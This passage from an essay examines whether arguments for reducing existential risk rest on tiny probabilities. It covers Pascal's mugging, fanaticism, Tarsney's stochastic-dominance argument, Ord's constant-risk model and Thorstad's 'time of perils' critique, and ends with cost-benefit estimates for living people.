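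AI safety may be partly like this. Many people in the field think some respected projects raise the risk, for instance by speeding up AI development, but they disagree about which ones. Thornley accepts that anyone considering such work should weigh the chance of causing a catastrophe along with the chance of preventing one.

In the invented example, suppose the programme has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 1 in 1,000 and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is then 1 in 5,000, and the average share falls to 1 in 50 million. At 50% each way, the expected reduction is zero. Research into which projects help would then be more valuable than another worker.

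### Balfour's pint

Some actions do have only a minute chance of preventing a catastrophe, and anyone who maximises expected value has to decide whether to take them. In Balfour's dialogue, the mugger tells Pascal's descendant that a secret organisation is about to release a plague to wipe out humanity. He says that a brewery that also develops vaccines could stop it but is £2 short on its electricity bill, so the descendant can save the world by buying him a pint.

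Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion. If the plague is real, he gives the story about the brewery one in a million. Together that makes one in a quadrillion. But the Earth could support about ten quadrillion future lives, so the pint is worth

(1 ÷ 1 quadrillion) × 10 quadrillion lives = 10 lives

Pascal protests that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out later anyway. This reduces the value of the pint to a tenth of a life, or about 2,000 days (Balfour mistakenly writes 200), but Pascal still buys it.

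Bostrom's original mugger needed magic, but Balfour's needs only a far-fetched story, and Pascal can invent one about anything he does. If he drives to one shop, he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. If he drives to the other, he supports a business whose bright orange packaging might one day put a politician in a reckless mood. Pascal hopes that these possibilities cancel out. The mugger replies that they are very unlikely to cancel exactly, and that with so much at stake, even the smallest imbalance outweighs ordinary considerations such as which shop has better groceries.

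Ord's estimates may show that there are good reasons to work on existential risk that don't depend on minute probabilities, but they don't give Pascal, or anyone else who maximises expected value, a reason to turn down the pint.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

An obvious way out is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended a view of this kind in 2019.

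The simplest way to discount small probabilities is to ignore every outcome whose probability falls below a threshold, but any outcome can be divided into more detailed outcomes that each fall below it. For example, Ord estimates a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe over the next century, which contains about 3 billion seconds. If catastrophes that begin in different seconds count as different outcomes, their average probability is about 1 in 19 billion. A person who ignored each of these outcomes would ignore the entire risk.

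A better version ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes. Kosonen argues that this wouldn't remove extinction from the calculation, because there are meaningful probabilities of outcomes both better and worse than extinction. She also doubts that rationality requires any specific threshold.

*An epistemic defense of rounding down*, by Rethink Priorities, lists the usual complaints about treating very small probabilities as zero, among them that principles of choice shouldn't suddenly change at some probability and that the rule gives bad advice, or none, about options below the threshold. Rethink Priorities thinks that rounding down fares better if the reason for it is that our evidence is too coarse to distinguish between tiny probabilities. Pascal can't tell from anything he knows whether the brewery story has a chance of one in a quadrillion or one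 in a quintillion, so he may sometimes be right to call it zero. This seems a good reason to refuse the pint, but it is a poor reason to ignore a 1 in 10 million share of a programme that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, because the share is exactly as well supported by evidence as the larger figure.

In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) considers whether Pascal could protect himself by allowing for his own mistakes. In his simplest model, half of all muggers have a 1 in 10<sup>16</sup> chance of being honest and half have a 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> chance, and Pascal can't tell them apart. Each mugger asks for a wallet worth one unit and makes an offer worth 1.5 units by Pascal's estimate of the mugger's honesty. If he estimates the higher chance, his estimate is probably too high, the offer is really worth about 0.75 units, and he should refuse. If he estimates the lower chance,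 the mugger has had to promise so much more that the offer is really worth about 7,500 units. Pascal should therefore pay only the muggers he thinks are less likely to be honest.

That does not prevent Pascal's mugging, but Russell's discussion contains a useful warning for people who sincerely estimate small probabilities. Someone whose estimates are equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low will overestimate on average, because the upward errors are much larger. For example, the average of 10<sup>-14</sup>, 10<sup>-15</sup> and 10<sup>-16</sup> is nearly four times the middle figure.

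### The cost of every option

Some philosophers think it would be better to accept fanaticism. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, accepts it because he finds the alternatives worse. According to a summary of the paper, his main argument starts with a good that is certain. A gamble with a 99.9999% chance of saving vastly more lives seems better. Each further step multiplies the chance by 0.999999 and raises the number of lives enormously, and the new gamble again seems better than the last. After about 21 million such steps, the chance of saving anyone is below 1 in a billion. If each gamble is better than the one before, the last should be better than the certain good at the start.

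One way to resist this argument for fanaticism is to say that at some step no increase in the number of lives could make up for losing a millionth of the probability. The other is to deny that betterness is transitive and accept that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Wilkinson also argues that theories without fanaticism make practical decisions depend on beliefs about far-off events that our actions can't affect. He adds that some of these theories recommend choices that a person knows she would reject if she learned more.

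In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas reach a similar impasse without recommending fanaticism. They argue that every theory must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. In a summary of their paper, Francis says it would be timid to run out of toilet paper for fear that a car will hit you on the way to the shop, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party in case your lottery ticket wins tomorrow. Beckstead and Thomas find that timid theories demand implausible caution when the stakes are high, and that even these theories recommend some long shots.

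Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, replies that these arguments count against only some of the views between the extremes, and that the problems they raise for the others also affect fanaticism. He compares expected value to classical mechanics, which works well for ordinary objects but fails for very small or very fast ones. The comparison is reassuring, but physicists eventually found a theory that covers the extremes, and philosophers have not yet found such a theory for gambles that most of them accept.

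### Tarsney's background uncertainty

Christian Tarsney thinks he can settle many of these cases with a principle that almost nobody disputes, which is that one should never choose a *stochastically dominated* option (Tarsney 2019, *Exceeding Expectations*). One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads, because it offers the same chance of winning at least $1 and a better chance of winning $2.

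This seems too weak to apply to long shots. A small chance of preventing a catastrophe doesn't dominate saving one life for certain, since it is much less likely to achieve any good at all. But Tarsney considers people who care about the total value in the world, most of which doesn't depend on their choices. The total includes the value of everyone who has ever lived and perhaps of beings on distant planets, and nobody knows how large it is. Suppose someone thinks it is 50% likely to fall within a range a billion lives wide.

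Saving one life makes the difference between reaching any given total value and missing it only if the rest of the world falls short by less than one life's worth. With so much uncertainty, the chance of that is about 1 in a billion at most. Preventing a catastrophe would add so much value that the world would pass that total from almost any starting point. So if the long shot's chance of success is well above 1 in a billion, it gives a better chance of reaching any given total, provided that very high and very low totals don't become improbable too quickly. The long shot then stochastically dominates saving the one life, so the person has to take it whatever she thinks of fanaticism.

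Below the threshold, she may choose either option. If the chance is 10<sup>-30</sup>, a future of 10<sup>52</sup> lives gives the long shot an expected value of 10<sup>22</sup> lives, but Tarsney thinks she may still save the one life instead. A larger future would hardly change this, because success already takes the world's total value past almost any other total. The threshold rises with the value of the certain alternative. If the alternative is saving 100 lives, the threshold is about 1 in 10 million, which is the average share in the invented programme.

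In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026), Tarsney argues that our uncertainty about the rest of the world is far wider than a billion lives, partly because nobody knows how many animals have lived or whether their lives were good. This wider uncertainty lowers the threshold. He considers a donor with $3,500, about enough to save one life through a good health charity. On an optimistic estimate, $100 billion would cut existential risk by one percentage point, so $3,500 would cut it by about 1 in 3 billion. He divides this by a hundred, since survival might not lead to a very valuable future, and gets about 1 in 300 billion, which is still above his new threshold. A much more cautious estimate, about 1 in 700 trillion, is below it. He thinks a careful analysis would probably favour donating to reduce existential risk.

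The argument won't persuade someone who cares about the good she does herself and not about the total. She may find it bizarre that her choice of charity should depend on how many fish lived in the Jurassic, and Wilkinson counts that kind of dependence as a drawback of rejecting fanaticism. The wider uncertainty can also bring back the obligation to buy the pint. Given to a good charity, £2 would save a little under a thousandth of a life. If the uncertainty is a billion lives wide, the pint's one-in-a-quadrillion chance is several hundred times too small to make buying it obligatory. If it is a trillion lives wide, which is less than Tarsney now believes, Pascal has to buy the pint, at least on the probabilities he first gave. Tarsney generally responds to such cases by saying that the principle has better support than our intuitions about long shots, and that we would have made "an unexpected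 and practically important discovery".

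## What a high risk does to the value of the future

The case for buying the pint from Balfour's mugger depends on ten quadrillion future lives, most of them many thousands of years away. If the risk stayed at 1 in 6 per century, humanity would almost certainly not survive that long, so a high estimate of the risk also reduces the expected number of future lives that a catastrophe would prevent.

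### Ord's constant-risk model

Ord noticed this before his critics did. *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (Ord 2014) presents a simple model in which the value of reducing existential risk is "large, but not overwhelming", and he explained it again to Wiblin and colleagues in 2020. In this *constant-risk model*, every century carries the same existential risk, r, and every century that humanity survives has the same value, v. People can lower the risk only in their own century.

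Surviving the present century is then worth

v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v/r

The first term is this century, the second is the next century multiplied by the chance of surviving it, and so on. An action that removes a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by f × r, so it is worth

f × r × v/r = fv

Halving this century's risk yields the same gain whether the risk is high or low. At a risk of 1 in 6, surviving this century is worth 6v, and halving the risk raises the chance of survival by 1/12, for a gain of v/2. At a risk of 1 in 100, survival is worth 100v, and halving the risk raises its chance by 1/200, again a gain of v/2.

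Ord also considers work that halves the risk in every century, for instance by making humanity better at managing risks in general. If the risk is 50% per century, humanity lasts two centuries on average, and halving the risk raises that to four. If the risk is 1%, humanity lasts 100 centuries on average, and halving the risk raises that to 200. The second gain is fifty times the first, although the starting risk is fifty times lower.

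Ord concludes that a low risk is no reason to neglect the problem, because a low risk means a long future, which people who call the risk small forget. He thinks his allies may also be wrong to argue that the work matters because the risk is high. Koehler suggested that a high risk might be easier to halve, since it could come from something stupid that people could easily stop doing. Ord guesses that halving a risk is about equally hard at any level, unless catastrophe is nearly certain.

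A value that is "not overwhelming" can still be large. With ten billion people alive, a century contains a trillion years of human life, so halving this century's risk would gain 500 billion of them. But removing a trillionth of the risk would gain only one year, and speculation about distant galaxies can't raise that figure.

### Thorstad's case against the pessimists

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, uses this model to argue against people who combine high estimates of the risk with claims of astronomical value. He thinks Ord's figures are inflated, but here he grants them and argues that they weaken the case for astronomical value. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) describes a similar effect in economics, where people who expect extinction have a reason to consume early and less incentive to prevent extinction.

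If an action removes a fixed number of percentage points from the risk, it is worth less when the risk is higher. Cutting the risk from 20% to 19% gains 0.05v, and cutting it from 2% to 1% gains ten times as much. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies this to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate for a $250 billion biosecurity programme. They credited the programme with a million years of human history for each extinction it prevented, but a world saved from a pandemic may still be destroyed by AI. On one of their three estimates of the danger from pandemics, the programme costs $18 to $50 per year of life. If total risk is 20% per century and the programme helps only in this one, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

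But Ord's estimate of the danger from pandemics is far higher. He puts the risk at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 6 for all existential risks combined. With those figures, the same calculation gives a cost of about $125 per year of life, which is close to the charities' cost even if the risk never falls.

Under the constant-risk model, Pascal also has good reason not to hand over his £2. A one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving six centuries of human life is worth about two days of one person's life, while a charity that saves a year of life for $100 could save more than a week with the £2. If the risk stays as high as Ord thinks it is now, the future does not have the astronomical value that critics object to.

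Later centuries might be worth more than this one, since they may have more people with better lives. If each century's value grows with the square of the number of centuries from now, removing a tenth of a 20% risk is worth only 4.5v, while the same action would be worth about 5 million v at a risk of 0.02%. Exponential growth is harder for Thorstad to deal with. At a risk of 1 in 6, the value of the future is infinite if each century is worth at least 20% more than the last. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of his paper, answers that nobody expects exponential growth to continue forever. If average income kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would pass $10<sup>100</sup> within 110 centuries.

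That seems right, but growth need not last forever to matter. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that advanced technology might create immense welfare in a short time, even if humanity is eventually doomed. The post also appeals to a non-zero chance of infinite value, but this doesn't help Ord because it assumes fanaticism.

### What changes if the perils end

Thorstad thinks the best way to keep both the high risk and the astronomical value is the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose the risk is 1 in 6 this century and 1 in 10,000 in every century afterwards. Surviving this century is then worth about 10,000v, and halving the present risk gains

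1/12 × 10,000v ≈ 833v

This is more than 1,600 times the gain in the constant-risk model. The size of the present risk matters again, because halving a risk of 1 in 100 would gain only 50v.

The gain shrinks quickly if the dangerous period is long or the later risk is not very low. Thorstad's figures for removing a tenth of this century's risk, when the risk is 20% per century until the perils end, are:

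| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 1 in 10,000 | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

*High risk, low reward* compares humanity at high risk to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on getting through it. If it lasts for a year, the person has no real hope of surviving and would do better to enjoy the time left. Ord expects the danger to last a few centuries, which is short enough for reducing the risk to remain valuable. If the risk were 1 in 6 per century for five centuries and 1 in 10,000 per century after that, halving this century's risk would still be worth about 400v.

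The stakes can therefore be enormous, but only if the hypothesis is true, and we can't infer from Ord's 1 in 6 estimate how likely that is. If the one-century version has a 10% chance of being true, and the risk otherwise stays at 1 in 6, halving the present risk is worth about 84v. If the chance is 1%, halving the risk is worth about 9v, and if it is 1 in 1,000, about 1.3v. Someone who gave the hypothesis a one-in-a-million chance could get back to an astronomical value only by assuming a far longer future, and that argument would be Pascalian even though the present risk is high.

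### Reasons to expect safety, and Thorstad's doubts

Ord calls the safe state *existential security*. Humanity would reach it by becoming wise enough to develop new technologies slowly and carefully, and by keeping the risk low from then on. He told Wiblin and colleagues that no global institution was possible five hundred years ago, when Europeans had only just crossed the Atlantic, but that the world is now closer to being able to build one.

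The hypothesis also implies that people alive now live at an extraordinary time, which Ord's colleague William MacAskill found suspicious. If humanity might last a million centuries, the chance that any given century is the most important seems to be about one in a million before looking at the evidence. Ord replies that some events, such as extinction, can happen only once, so an early one rules out any later one. Early centuries should therefore get a higher probability. About 5% of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which he thinks makes the starting chance closer to 1 in 20. Even someone who gives his reasoning only 10% weight should start at about 1 in 200. He admits that his method gives strange results for the past, since it implies that the most important time has almost certainly passed.

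Thorstad complains that Ord gives too little detail about how humanity will become wise. Some countries already contain more than 5% of the world's population, so a world government would have at most twenty times as many people to protect. Thorstad infers that it would care at most twenty times as much about existential risk, whereas the fall from 1 in 6 to 1 in 10,000 is about 1,700-fold. This argument is a little hasty, because risk need not fall in proportion to concern. A single treaty might remove most of a danger that rivalry created. But Thorstad is right that Ord doesn't show how such a large fall would come about.

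Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 economic model provides a more detailed argument. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Under some conditions, the best policy drives the risk towards zero quickly enough to give humanity a real chance of lasting billions of years. Thorstad considers this probably the best argument for the hypothesis but doubts that the model fits. The model treats consumption as the source of the risk, whereas the dangers Ord worries about most come from technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a country able to push asteroids away from the Earth could also push one towards it. And the model assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would prefer the others to pay.

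Space settlement doesn't convince Thorstad either. It would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, which contribute very little to Ord's estimate of total existential risk. He doubts that a machine able to take over the Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists".

Thorstad's most important omission is one of the main routes to safety. In a footnote, he sets aside the possibility that advanced AI might itself end the perils, for instance by putting one entity in charge of managing the other risks.

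### Replies to Thorstad

*Extinction risk and longtermism* discusses this possibility. Nuclear war is a *state risk*, which people face for as long as the weapons exist, while superhuman AI may be a *transition risk*, which they face once. If humanity gets through the transition, that danger may be over. This helps Ord, but it isn't enough by itself, because the risks in his table add up to about 9% even without AI, and at that rate humanity would last only about 11 centuries on average. The other risks would have to fall too. The post suggests that a benign AI with a permanent advantage over all its rivals might reduce them, but if the AI turned out not to be benign, its permanent control would itself be an existential catastrophe.

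The post also objects to using a single rate of extinction when nobody knows the true one. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year. At that rate, humanity has less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the rate is at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely to be right, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18%, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the lower rate is right. A modest chance that the risk is low, or will become low, can therefore account for most of the expected value of the future.

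The post puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10%, and concludes that longtermists don't need tiny probabilities. When a reader asked why the figure wasn't 0.5% or 50%, the answer was that it was just a subjective judgement. The estimate seems reasonable, but it has even less evidence behind it than Ord's figure of 1 in 10 for AI. In the invented research programme, a 10% chance of lasting safety would turn a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe into a 1 in 10,000 chance of securing a very long future.

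A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad's forum post about his paper, thinks Thorstad makes a large fall in risk sound stranger than it is. The commenter argues that engineers routinely make failures thousands of times less likely, and that civilisation ought to be harder to break than an aeroplane. But humanity can't learn from its own extinction the way engineers learn from crashes. Ord says people will have to get better at reasoning about disasters that have never happened.

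### The lives of people alive today

An existential catastrophe might also kill nearly everyone now living, which is a reason to prevent it whatever happens in later centuries. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for things like road safety. They combine Ord's estimates of a 10% risk from AI, a 3% risk from engineered pandemics and a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war, though such a war need not be an existential catastrophe. The combined risk is about 17% over a century, or 1.85% over a decade. If such a catastrophe kills at least five billion people out of a population of under nine billion, the average American has about a 1% chance of being killed by one in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

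Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley propose a decade of spending on vaccines, pathogen monitoring, AI safety research and measures against nuclear war, at a cost of less than $400 billion. They assume that this would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion. About $517 billion of that benefit goes to Americans alive today, which exceeds the plan's cost even without counting foreigners or future generations.

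The estimate that the plan would cut risk by 0.1 percentage points is a judgement, supported by illustrations but not proven. The plan breaks even at about 0.06 points, so it would still be worthwhile if the estimate were somewhat too high, but not if it were ten times too high. The calculation also uses Ord's 10% estimate for AI as a chance of mass death, although he includes futures in which people survive but lose control. Leaving out the risk from AI would lower the total over the decade to about 0.8%, and the plan would have to remove about an eighth of that to achieve the 0.1-point cut.

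Here a high risk helps Ord's case. A person saved from a catastrophe this decade gets most of the benefit within a few decades, so dangers in later centuries hardly reduce it. If the risk were ten times lower and the plan removed the same fraction of it, the benefit would be about $65 billion, too little to justify the plan. But for pandemics, Shulman and Thornley don't need forecasts of unprecedented events. COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion by one estimate, so lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year.

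Thorstad accepts that his arguments do little against work that is worthwhile for living people alone. It is less clear whether a donor should put that work first. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* assumes a 1% risk this century and a project that removes a hundredth of it for $1 billion a year. It estimates an average cost of $9,200 per year of life, counting only people now alive. If the cost falls in proportion as the risk rises, Ord's risk estimate of 1 in 6 lowers it to about $550. That is far less than the tens of thousands of dollars at which many governments value a year of life, but still several times what the best global health charities spend to provide one.
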